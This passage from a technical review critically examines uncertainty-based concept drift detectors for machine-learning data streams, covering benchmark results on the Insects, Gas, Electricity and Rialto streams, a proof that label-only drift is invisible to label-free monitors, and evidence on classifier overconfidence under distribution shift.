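For the Insects streams, Souza and colleagues recorded mosquitoes flying through a beam of infrared light. Mosquitoes' wingbeat rate changes with temperature, so the researchers arranged the recordings by temperature and then removed the temperature from the data. In the Abrupt version, the temperature jumps five times. In the Incremental version, it climbs slowly from 20 to 40°C. The other two versions used here repeat such climbs, one with a sudden drop between them and the other with a slow descent.

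Some of the other streams are less suitable for testing drift detectors. The Electricity stream has such long runs of identical labels that repeating the last label is more accurate than a naive Bayes classifier that resets when the detector DDM signals drift (85.3 versus 81.2 percent). The Gas measurements were independent of one another, and nobody has explained well why the dataset lists them in that order. Any drift in that stream depends partly on the order.

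### UDD's results on real streams

The next table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for the eight classification streams. MCC is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses, even when one class is much more common than the others. KDDCUP99 is a stream of network connections, some of them attacks.

| Stream | Retrainings | Never retrained | Evenly spaced | KSWIN, limited | UDD | ADWIN on errors (retrainings) |
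|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects Abrupt | 9 | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0.516 | 0.497 (9) |
| Insects Incremental | 4 | 0.052 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.242 | 0.251 (3) |
| Insects Incremental-abrupt | 22 | 0.292 | 0.483 | 0.464 | 0.522 | 0.516 (23) |
| Insects Incremental-reoccurring | 10 | 0.114 | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.208 | 0.239 (13) |
| KDDCUP99 | 20 | 0.663 | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.964 | 0.984 (61) |
| Gas | 39 | 0.255 | 0.469 | 0.325 | 0.484 | 0.480 (49) |
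| Electricity | 13 | 0.139 | 0.362 | 0.254 | 0.436 | 0.471 (45) |
| Rialto | 14 | 0.534 | 0.561 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.600 (116) |

Among the strategies that used few labels, UDD came first on seven streams and tied with KSWIN on Rialto. It also beat a version of ADWIN that monitored all the true errors on three streams, but that version ran with default settings, while UDD was tuned to each stream.

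KSWIN did worse than evenly spaced retraining on seven of the eight streams, perhaps because its strongest alarms tend to cluster around the same few changes. Evenly spaced retraining is therefore the stronger baseline for UDD. Averaged over the eight streams, MCC was 0.313 without retraining, 0.454 with evenly spaced retraining and 0.494 with UDD, so a schedule that ignored the data achieved 78 percent of UDD's gain over no retraining.

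At least one of UDD's leads is also small enough to be due to chance. Baier and colleagues report repeated runs only for the random schedule, but Winter and colleagues ran a similar dropout detector five times on Gas, and its MCC had a standard deviation of 0.044. UDD's lead on Gas over the better of the random and even schedules was only 0.012. On the other streams that both studies used, UDD's lead was larger than the corresponding standard deviation, though not by much on Insects Incremental-reoccurring (0.011 against 0.007).

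UDD also had the lowest error of the strategies that use few labels on both regression streams. For hourly bicycle rentals, its typical error was 130 rentals, compared with 145 for evenly spaced retraining and 171 without retraining. On the air pollution stream, UDD's error was 1.15, compared with 1.17 without retraining. Every other strategy, including ADWIN with all the true errors, did worse than never retraining. The air pollution results therefore offer little evidence of drift, although Baier and colleagues treat the usually poor results without retraining as proof that all ten streams contain it.

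The plots mentioned earlier group each stream's predictions into tenths by uncertainty. Accuracy was highest in the least uncertain tenth and lowest in the most uncertain. Baier and colleagues left out KDDCUP99 because its entropy values were too skewed to divide into ten groups. UDD kept retraining the networks behind these plots, so the plots do not show how well uncertainty tracks errors once a network is out of date, which is when the operator needs the alarm.

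### Five ways to measure uncertainty

Winter and colleagues kept most of this design but compared five sources of uncertainty on seven of the same streams. They trained each network on the first 5 percent of the stream and, after each alarm, retrained it with the latest 1 percent added to the training data. The table shows MCC averaged over five runs.

| Stream | Single softmax pass | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | SWAG | ASH-P |
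|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.455 | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.460 | 0.459 |
| Electricity | 0.424 | 0.421 | 0.405 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Rialto | 0.537 | 0.553 | 0.527 | 0.540 | 0.539 |
| Insects Abrupt | 0.519 | 0.509 | 0.503 | 0.514 | 0.508 |
| Insects Incremental | 0.241 | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.231 |
| Insects Incremental-abrupt | 0.530 | 0.525 | 0.518 | 0.445 | 0.531 |
| Insects Incremental-reoccurring | 0.253 | 0.247 | 0.236 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
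| Average | 0.423 | 0.422 | 0.417 | 0.426 | 0.421 |

The averages differ by less than 0.01, while retraining raised MCC by about 0.14. The single softmax pass, which adds almost no computation, did as well as the more elaborate methods. Favorable tuning doesn't explain this, because a softmax pass has no settings to tune, whereas Winter and colleagues tried 12 combinations of variant and pruning level for ASH and several settings each for dropout, ensembles and SWAG.

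Winter and colleagues had expected better calibration to improve drift detection. SWAG was much better calibrated than the other methods on six of the seven streams, but its average MCC was barely higher. One likely reason is that a drift detector does not need full calibration, because even an overconfident network can become less confident when the inputs become harder.

MCC is a poor measure of this, though, because each method changes the predictions as well as the alarms. SWAG had one of its best results on Insects Incremental, where it scored 0.301 and the other methods scored at most 0.241. But SWAG networks retrained at even intervals also scored 0.301, so the lead came from better predictions, not better-timed alarms.

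### Better timing or just more retraining?

To test the effect of timing, Winter and colleagues also retrained the SWAG networks equally often at even intervals or at random times.

| Stream | Retrainings | Never retrained | Timed by uncertainty | Evenly spaced | Random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 52 | 0.299 | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.380 |
| Electricity | 7 | 0.191 | 0.419 | 0.346 | 0.351 |
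| Insects Abrupt | 6 | 0.480 | 0.514 | 0.459 | 0.484 |
| Insects Incremental | 4 | 0.100 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.293 |
| Rialto | 52 | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| Insects Incremental-abrupt | 25 | 0.299 | 0.445 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| Insects Incremental-reoccurring | 21 | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.344 | 0.320 |

Retraining timed by uncertainty beat retraining at even intervals on three streams, tied on one and lost on three. The loss on Rialto is several times larger than the variation between runs, although Winter and colleagues describe the differences there as slight. On average, retraining at even intervals raised MCC from 0.293 to 0.411 and timing it by uncertainty raised MCC to 0.426, so the even schedule achieved 89 percent of the gain.

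The timing of retraining should matter most when the data change suddenly, which fits the result on Insects Abrupt, where uncertainty-based detection did best. When the temperature changes all the time, no moment is much better than another, and regular retraining does well. Uncertainty-based detection also did best on Gas and Electricity, but those results are harder to interpret because the order of the Gas data is unexplained and Electricity has long runs of identical labels.

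These results conflict with those of Baier and colleagues, whose detector beat the even schedule on all seven of these streams. The studies used different sources of uncertainty and ADWIN settings, and Winter and colleagues checked the timing only for SWAG. SWAG scored far below the other four methods on Insects Incremental-abrupt, so the check might have given a different result on that stream with dropout or a single softmax pass.

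Studies of other detectors also suggest that the timing of retraining often matters little. *The Window Dilemma* cites *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* by Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) for the point that frequent alarms tend to raise accuracy. In *The Window Dilemma*'s own tests on Insects Abrupt, a random forest retrained on every 500 inputs, with no drift detector, reached an accuracy of 69.8 percent. An adaptive forest with built-in drift detectors reached 66.7 percent when it received labels on the same schedule.

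However, more frequent retraining can lower accuracy. *The Window Dilemma* also compared a Hoeffding tree that was reset every 60 inputs with one that was reset whenever ADWIN detected a rise in errors. The fixed schedule was more accurate on Electricity (86.0 against 83.9 percent) and Rialto (53.9 against 44.5 percent). It was far less accurate on Insects Abrupt (40.0 against 61.3 percent), probably because 60 inputs are too few to learn six classes.

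### Why accuracy after retraining is a poor test of a detector

Most real streams have no marked drift points, so both studies judge a detector by how well the network predicts after retraining. Cerqueira and colleagues object that this confuses the detector's quality with the model's ability to adapt. *The Window Dilemma* calls it a logical fallacy to conclude that a detector has found real drift because predictions improved.

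With UDD, a detector that responds more slowly to drift could end up with the better network, because the experts label the latest 1 percent of the stream after an alarm. In the balanced version of Insects Abrupt, that is 528 inputs. If the alarm comes 100 inputs after a sudden change, 428 of the labeled inputs date from before the change. A detector that takes 528 inputs to respond gets only new data.

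Retraining can also help when there is no drift. The original training set is only 5 percent of the stream, so an extra 1 percent makes it a fifth larger. On Gas, it grows from about 695 to 834 examples, and a network with five hidden layers would probably benefit from the extra examples wherever in the stream they came from. This affects the comparison with a network that is never retrained, but not the comparisons with retraining at random or evenly spaced times, which use the same number of labels. Souza and colleagues similarly point out that falling accuracy does not prove that a stream contains drift, because a poorly trained classifier or noisy data can also cause it.

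Labels can also bring little benefit. On Rialto, Winter and colleagues' softmax detector triggered 43 retrainings, which required labels for up to 43 percent of the stream, but MCC rose only from 0.532 to 0.537.

The Insects streams allowed a direct test because Souza and colleagues published the positions of the sudden temperature changes. All five changes in the Abrupt version fall within the part of the stream that Baier and colleagues used for testing. UDD raised nine alarms there, so at least four were repeats or false alarms. Neither study reports when the alarms came, so we can't tell how many of the five changes UDD caught or how quickly.

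The choice of streams can also affect which detector performs best. Souza and colleagues compared DDM with CUSUM, another error-based detector, on three sets of three streams. DDM performed better on the first set, the two were about equal on the second, and CUSUM performed better on the third. Four of Baier and colleagues' ten real streams, and four of Winter and colleagues' seven, are versions of the same insect recordings.

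### Tuning with knowledge an operator would not have

Baier and colleagues' rule for setting ADWIN's sensitivity needs no labels, so an operator could use it, but it can tune the detector to noise. In Insects Abrupt, the validation data end at 15 percent of the stream, and the first jump in temperature comes at 27 percent in the balanced version, so a temperature jump cannot have caused any alarm ADWIN raises on the validation data. An operator also cannot set aside a percentage of a stream whose final length is unknown, but could set aside a fixed number of inputs instead.

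Winter and colleagues used a different value of ADWIN's parameter δ for different streams, without giving a rule for choosing it:

| Streams | δ |
|---|---|
| Gas, Insects Incremental-abrupt, Insects Incremental-reoccurring | 0.1 |
| Insects Abrupt, Insects Incremental | 0.002 |
| Electricity | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rialto | 10⁻²⁰ |

The effect is large even though δ appears inside a logarithm. In the earlier worked example, with 1,000 inputs on each side of the change, the variance-based threshold for mean entropy would be 0.047 with δ = 0.1 and 0.190 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. Mean entropy rose by 0.178, so ADWIN would raise an alarm with the first setting but not yet with the second.

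With δ = 10⁻²⁰, false alarms should be practically impossible if the values are independent and their mean is constant. All five methods still triggered between 43 and 52 retrainings on Rialto. Either the average uncertainty was changing constantly, as it might with the weather, or successive values were far from independent. In both cases, the operator can use δ to adjust the number of retrainings, but not to predict how many alarms will be useless.

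Winter and colleagues chose the other settings, such as the number of dropout passes, by running the main experiment with each option and comparing MCC over all predictions. This comparison needs every label in the stream, including those that arrive after an operator would have to choose. Each option ran with only one random seed, so many of the differences were probably noise. On Electricity, for example, 75 dropout passes gave an MCC of 0.363 and 100 passes gave 0.415.

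Cerqueira and colleagues propose a fairer procedure that tunes a detector on all datasets but one and tests it on the one left out. Most of the detectors they tried did better with settings chosen this way than with their defaults. An operator with old labelled streams could do the same. But if the best δ really varies from 0.1 to 10⁻²⁰, a setting tuned on one stream may work badly on another.

### A correlation that depends on labels

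In *On the Connection between Concept Drift and Uncertainty in Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, Lobo, Laña and colleagues (2023) observed that studies and software tools had taken the link between drift and uncertainty for granted, and set out to demonstrate it. They generated 1,000 data points in which the target was a linear function of one input plus noise, and changed the line's slope and intercept after the first 500. They measured uncertainty as the gap between the predictions of two regression models, one predicting a low value for the target and the other a high value.

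After the change, the prediction error and the gap rose together, with a correlation of 0.98. Lobo and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence can indicate drift without labels.

The experiment does not support this conclusion, because both models kept learning from the true target values. The inputs came from the same normal distribution throughout, and only their relation to the target changed. Two fixed models would therefore have kept producing the same range of gaps while their errors grew. The gap widened because the models were adjusting to the new target values, so the correlation is little evidence of how a monitor without access to those values would perform.

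### Comparisons since 2024

Newer studies have not replaced these results, because the larger recent comparisons leave out detectors that monitor uncertainty without labels. *The Window Dilemma* tested two detectors that monitor errors and two that monitor inputs. Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors, all of which monitor errors, on 16 streams, including versions of Insects. They used the known drift points to count detections and false alarms, and they distinguished false alarms from repeated alarms about the same drift. That distinction would help in judging UDD's nine alarms on Insects Abrupt.

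*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) lists both UDD and PUDD, the detector by Lu and colleagues, as examples of uncertainty-based detection. PUDD's score requires the true label, however, so its results don't show how well monitoring works without labels. *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (2024) is closer to UDD. It estimates uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of privacy-preserving models and passes that estimate to a detector such as ADWIN or KSWIN.

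The closest recent evidence is on STUDD, which monitors how often a second model fails to imitate the classifier. Cerqueira and colleagues included it among the 14 detectors in their 2026 benchmark, which used seven real datasets with drifts inserted at known points. They ran ADWIN on the classifier's errors and also used it as the change detector within STUDD, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows each one's average rank, where 1 is best.

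| Inserted drift | STUDD, abrupt | ADWIN on errors, abrupt | STUDD, gradual | ADWIN on errors, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with high values of one feature disappear | 6.4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Features trade places | 6.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| One class becomes rarer | 9.9 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| One class takes on another's label | 9.6 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

STUDD ranked ahead of the error monitor in three of the eight comparisons, all involving feature changes. It ranked behind whenever the classes or labels changed. The classifier in this benchmark learned from the true label after every prediction, so STUDD benefited indirectly from labels when the relation between inputs and classes changed. With a fixed classifier, it could not have detected that kind of drift.

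## Which drifts can no uncertainty monitor see?

A fixed classifier's uncertainty cannot reveal a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the inputs stay the same. A better uncertainty method or a more sensitive detector does not help, because its uncertainty scores contain no information about the change. How much this matters in practice depends on how often such drifts occur, and there is little evidence about that.

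### The proof

Suppose the classifier does not change after training, and let U be its uncertainty score for an input X.

1. The score depends only on the input and, for methods such as Monte Carlo dropout, on random numbers R drawn independently of the data. It can be written as U = g(X, R), which does not contain the label.
2. The chance that the score is at most u is therefore P(U ≤ u) = Σ P(x) × P(g(x, R) ≤ u), where the sum runs over all inputs x.
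3. The second factor depends only on the classifier and the random numbers, which a drift does not affect. If P(X) also stays the same, the sum stays the same for every u.
4. The detector reads only the scores, so it raises alarms exactly as often as it would have without the drift.

The last step also assumes that the order of the inputs follows the same pattern as before. If similar inputs began to arrive in longer runs, a detector might respond to that change, but it would not be responding to the labels.

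Suppose a company's mail filter has a confidence of 0.95 on every message and errs on 5 percent of them. One message in ten is a newsletter, and the filter always lets newsletters through. The company then decides to count every newsletter as spam. The same kinds of messages keep arriving, but the filter is now wrong about every newsletter, so its error rate rises from 5 to 14.5 percent. The mean of one minus confidence stays at 0.05 and mean entropy at 0.286 bits. Lowering the detector's threshold would produce more alarms, but it would have produced just as many before the decision.

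Hinder and colleagues describe drift as statistical dependence on time. Inputs drift if they depend on time, and real drift means that the label depends on time even when the input is known. A record of inputs and their arrival times can reveal only the first kind of dependence.

The proof covers everything a monitor can compute from the inputs and fixed models, including any combination of scores. A change in P(Y|X) alone therefore cannot make fixed models start to disagree, because whether two of them disagree about an input depends only on that input. Solozobov, however, suggests that if several models start to disagree while the features show no drift, a change in P(Y|X) or an attack is the more probable cause.

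### What experiments can add

Solozobov tested the limit on 1,370,742 loans made through Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. He trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans and compared each later year with 2008 on four label-free measures. Two of them use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share). A change from an 80/20 to a 50/50 mix has a PSI of 0.42, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift. The other two are the entropy of the predictions and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between confidence distributions.

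He then flipped the labels of a share of the loans, rising from 3 percent in 2009 to 25 percent from 2013 onward, and left the features unchanged. If the flips were random, a classifier that erred on 20 percent of the loans would err on 35 percent after a quarter of the labels had flipped. In a separate test, he added noise to three features, including income, with and without label flips. The table shows the results for 2013.

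| Change to the 2013 loans | PSI of predicted probabilities | PSI of features | Entropy | Confidence distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| 25% of labels flipped | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in features | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Noise in features, 20% of labels flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |

Flipping labels did not change any measure in any of the ten years, because the classifier was fixed and the software computed the measures without the labels. Any change would have meant that labels had leaked into the calculation, so Solozobov calls the result a "structural verification". It confirms that the software worked as intended, but it adds no support to the proof, which does not depend on experimental evidence. It also does not show how often labels change in this way in real lending.

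Lukats and colleagues, whose benchmark Solozobov cites as confirming the limit, also inferred it rather than measured it. They ran seven detectors that never use labels on 11 real streams, but they state the limit before the experiments, reasoning that the detectors read only the features. D3, one of the detectors they recommend, trains a second classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones and signals drift if it succeeds. If only the labels change, old and new inputs have the same distribution, and no classifier can do better than guess which are which. The benchmark could not have measured how often detectors miss such a change, because the only stream with exactly known drift points is the Abrupt version of Insects, where temperature changes alter the inputs.

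### Do inputs change whenever labels do?

Baier and colleagues assume that in most real settings a change in P(Y|X) comes with some change in the inputs, but give no evidence. The assumption is plausible for their main example, a production line. Worn machines, new raw materials and a warmer factory can all affect the quality of the parts and are likely to affect the sensor readings too.

An uncertainty monitor misses drift when something that affects the label leaves no trace in the inputs. Baier and colleagues note that models usually leave out some relevant factors, called "hidden context", because nobody can measure them all. Suppose a factory switches to a glue that fails on 10 percent of parts instead of 2 percent, and no sensor registers the change. The defect rate rises while the sensor readings stay the same.

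Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), who tested their own detector on data from the telecoms company Ericsson, write in *Time to Retrain?* that there is "no guarantee" that the two kinds of change happen together. They observe that many methods presented as detecting concept drift monitor only P(X) and rely on the two changes coinciding.

Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, analyzed when an operator can detect a change before the labels arrive. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) summarizes the analysis in a table with four cases:

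| | P(Y\|X) changes | P(Y\|X) stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **P(X) changes** | Important and observable | Observable |
| **P(X) stays the same** | Important but unobservable | No drift |

"Important" here means that the change affects the rule for deciding between classes. Virtual drift is not important in this sense, although it can raise a fixed classifier's error rate, as in the example of the younger customers. When an "observable" drift changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), an operator without labels can observe only the change in the inputs. If Baier and colleagues are right, most real drifts belong in the top left cell, but an alarm there does not show that P(Y|X) has changed.

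A changed definition of the label belongs in the bottom left cell. Suppose a lender used to count a loan as in default after 90 days without payment and now does so after 60. The applicants are the same, but some loans that would have counted as good now count as defaults. No label-free monitor can detect this, but the lender doesn't need one because it made the change itself. If it has kept the payment histories, it can relabel old loans under the new definition and measure the classifier's new error rate immediately.

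Changes imposed from outside are more dangerous, and the inputs may not change until later. After the tax reform in the earlier example, taxpayers may eventually rearrange their finances to suit the new rules, which would change the inputs. But the first returns may look just like last year's. The assumption would then hold over several years but fail in the months when the operator most needs an alarm.

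The change in the inputs may also be too small to detect. Suppose a fraud classifier receives 100,000 payments a month with the familiar 80/20 mix of easy and hard inputs. Criminals then add 1,000 fraudulent payments that look like the easy, genuine ones, and the classifier misses them all. Its error rate rises from 10 to 10.9 percent. The inputs have changed, as the assumption requires, but the share of easy inputs rises only from 80 to 80.2 percent. The mean of one minus confidence falls by 0.0005, and ADWIN would need more than 1.5 million payments on each side of the change to detect that. A fall is also the wrong direction, since it means the classifier has become more certain on average, and this problem affects larger drifts too. An uncertainty monitor works only if the inputs change enough when the labels do, and in a way that makes the classifier less certain.

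In the unaltered Lending Club data, the share of loans that defaulted rose from 16 percent in 2013 to 27 percent in 2017, while entropy fell from 0.765 to 0.716. The higher default rate does not prove that the classifier made more errors or that P(Y|X) changed, but a lender watching entropy would have had no sign that defaults were becoming more common. An alarm on the inputs would not have helped much either, because the features had drifted in every year after 2008, with a PSI of at least 0.5 relative to that year.

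### Input changes that do not affect the score

An uncertainty monitor can also miss a drift that changes the inputs. If one kind of input replaces another and the classifier is equally confident about both, the distribution of the uncertainty score stays the same.

This can happen when the class frequencies change. The distribution of the inputs is a weighted average over the classes:

P(X) = Σ P(y) × P(X|y)

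If P(y) changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, P(X) usually changes too. With two classes, it always changes unless the inputs contain no information about the class. With three, the changes can cancel out. For example, if class C's inputs are distributed like an equal mixture of A's and B's, P(X) stays the same when C becomes rarer and A and B become more common by equal amounts.

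*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) presents methods that detect a change in class frequencies from a classifier's scores, without labels. Those scores show which class the classifier predicts, but an uncertainty score does not. For example, the predictions (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) favor opposite classes but have the same confidence and entropy.

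Suppose a classifier always has a confidence of 0.90, and 300 of every 1,000 inputs are positive. It flags 250 inputs, 225 of them correctly, so it misses 75 positives and raises 25 false alarms. Its error rate is 10 percent, as its confidence implies. The share of positives then rises to 500 in 1,000, while the inputs within each class stay the same:

| | 300 positives | 500 positives |
|---|---|---|
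| Inputs flagged | 250 | 393 |
| Positives missed | 75 | 125 |
| False alarms | 25 | 18 |
| Error rate | 10% | 14.3% |
| Mean of 1 − confidence | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The uncertainty score stays the same for every input, so no detector that uses only this score can find the drift. An operator can still detect it without labels by also monitoring the predicted classes, because counting the flagged inputs would reveal it.

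Even a test that uses labels can miss a drift. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, studied conformal test martingales, which score how typical each labelled example is compared with earlier ones and accumulate evidence when the pattern of scores changes. He drew 10,000 pairs (X, Y) from a normal distribution centered on (0, 0), with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, then moved the center. He used the original probability density of Y given X as the score. A move to (2, 2) drove the test statistic above 10²⁵⁵, overwhelming evidence of a change, but a much larger move to (20, 10) produced no evidence. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected value of Y rises by half as much as X, so the larger move left P(Y|X) unchanged.

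Solozobov cites this work as a formal treatment of drifts in which P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes. The work's own example is the reverse, a virtual drift that leaves the predictions as good as before. In both cases, no test can detect a change that leaves the distribution of its score the same. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) extends the result to all such scores, each of which has its own class of undetectable changes. An attacker who knows the score could exploit these changes.

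Hallberg Szabadváry found that combining his score with one based on distance from the original center made the large move detectable. Such combinations help when the inputs have changed and one score misses the change, but not in the mail filter example, where the inputs, and therefore all scores computed from them, stay the same.

### Classifiers that keep learning

The proof assumes that the function g is fixed. When a classifier learns from new labels, its weights depend on them, and its uncertainty can change even if the inputs do not. This is why uncertainty responded to changes in the labeling rule in the earlier experiments with a random forest and with regression models.

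Retraining without true labels does not have this effect. If a classifier learns from its own predictions, its new weights still depend only on the original training data, the new inputs and random numbers.

CDSeer, a detector developed by Pham and colleagues, counts how often the deployed classifier disagrees with a second model, the inspector, which is initially trained on the same data. Pham and colleagues state that the inspector cannot detect concept drift until it has been retrained during deployment. For this retraining, experts label a small sample of recent inputs, and the software spreads their labels to similar inputs. In the mail filter example, an inspector retrained on these labels would classify newsletters as spam while the filter still let them through, so the two would begin to disagree on about a tenth of all messages.

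A classifier that learns from late labels reacts late to drift. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* reports a test on an artificial stream of 100,000 inputs with three abrupt drifts and two equally common classes. An ensemble monitored its errors with ADWIN and reset members after alarms. When labels arrived 10,000 inputs late, so did the alarms, and accuracy stayed below 50 percent for longer periods. If only the relation between inputs and labels had changed, monitoring the ensemble's uncertainty instead could not have avoided the delay, because nothing in the ensemble would have changed in response until the first labels from after the drift arrived.

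## When does uncertainty mislead about a drift it could have seen?

A change in the inputs can affect a classifier's uncertainty and its error rate by different amounts or in different directions. The most common problem is overconfidence, where the classifier makes many more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs but becomes only slightly less confident, so a detector that monitors uncertainty raises the alarm late or not at all. Uncertainty can also rise while the classifier stays accurate, or fall while its error rate rises.

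### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of neural networks makes predictions with almost total confidence on extreme inputs. These networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

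As an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, the gap between the highest logit and the others grows steadily with the factor. Softmax probabilities depend only on these gaps, so the confidence approaches 1. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

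The theorem holds in almost every direction, provided no two classes have logits with identical slopes. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by 2 only means the input must be about twice as extreme to produce the same confidence.

Predictive uncertainty could mislead in a data stream when a faulty update makes every sensor report millivolts instead of volts. The readings become a thousand times larger, and the classifier may become nearly certain about every part it inspects. A simple check that each feature lies within its usual range would catch the fault.

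Pixel values are limited to a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of random noise until a network classified them with 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they clipped the pixel values to that range, at least 98.7 percent of the images still received confidence above 95 percent.

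An ensemble offers some protection because its ReLU networks, although each becomes confident, may favor different classes. If three of five networks choose one class and two choose another, the average approaches (0.6, 0.4), which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If all five choose the same class, the ensemble is as misleading as a single network.

Another remedy is to change the network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data. A monitor for such a network should track the extra class's probability, because entropy over all the classes could fall to nearly zero if the extra class received almost all the probability.

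### How calibration changes as the shift grows

Less extreme changes also make classifiers overconfident. In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted datasets. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the datasets reached or exceeded.

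| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones. Ensembles held up best on images, but not on a dataset of online advertisements in which Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the categorical values with random ones. On that dataset, the median ECE was 10.0 percent for the ensemble, 9.7 percent for a single network and 11.3 percent after temperature scaling.

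Comparing the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy is more useful for a drift monitor. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) reports both for classifiers trained on some subtypes of broad classes and then tested on others, as if a classifier had learned "dog" from some breeds and was tested on different ones. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three datasets and by 7 to 13 on a fourth. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points.

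The smaller the fall in confidence, the longer the alarm is delayed. If individual uncertainty scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, ADWIN with δ = 0.002 needs about 170 inputs on each side of the change to detect a 16-point fall, and about 4,800 on each side to detect a 2-point fall.

Tests by Roschewitz and Glocker allow the same comparison for other shifts. One method they tested, difference of confidences, assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as mean confidence, so its estimation error equals the gap between the two falls.

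| Change in the images | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial distortions | 2.7 |
| A new test set collected to resemble ImageNet's | 4.9 |
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 19.3 |
| Unseen subtypes of 17 classes of living things | 21.1 |
| Photographs to paintings, sketches and cartoons | 55.4 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 61.4 |

Confidence followed accuracy closely on the distorted CIFAR-10 images but not when the kind of image changed. A monitor that passes a test with artificial distortions may therefore still fail in use. Confidence can also mislead under artificial distortions, as in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), where mean confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 38 points on images with added noise. Checking whether a prediction stayed the same after small alterations to the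 image, such as blurring, helped to identify errors, but only under shifts for which labelled examples were already available.

### Newer networks

Some newer image networks start out underconfident, which makes their calibration under shift look better for monitoring than it is. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs, including ConvNeXt, with three older ones. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 percent of ImageNet's test images correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 percent because its confidence was too low. On a newly collected version of the test set, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

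Both results pose the same problem for a drift monitor, because uncertainty rises less than the error rate. Suppose an underconfident network's accuracy falls from 86 to 76 percent and its mean confidence from 77 to 70 percent. Calibration improves, since the gap shrinks from 9 points to 6, but uncertainty rises by only 7 points while the error rate rises by 10. Hekler and colleagues found that shifts generally increase confidence relative to accuracy in both generations of networks, though less in the newer one.

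Correcting the underconfidence on old data can worsen calibration once the data drift. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 3.4 points at the strongest, compared with no correction.

Satellite images provide a more severe example. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks. They fitted a small classifier to each encoder's output, then added simulated cloud to the test images. On two datasets where every encoder received the same color images, those pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an ECE of 2.3 percent in clear conditions and 44 percent at the third level of cloud. General-purpose encoders had ECEs of 2.4 and 25 percent. Calibration on clear images therefore did not predict the difference under cloud.

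Lehmann and colleagues link this to the encoders' representations. Distortion moved the representations from satellite-trained encoders less than those from general-purpose ones, but removed just as much of the information needed for the task. At the heaviest level of cloud, mean accuracy was 15 percent, yet nearly all predictions still passed a confidence threshold meant to filter out doubtful ones, so a monitor that counts low-confidence predictions would have found almost none.

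Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles solved the problem. Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions tend to be less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

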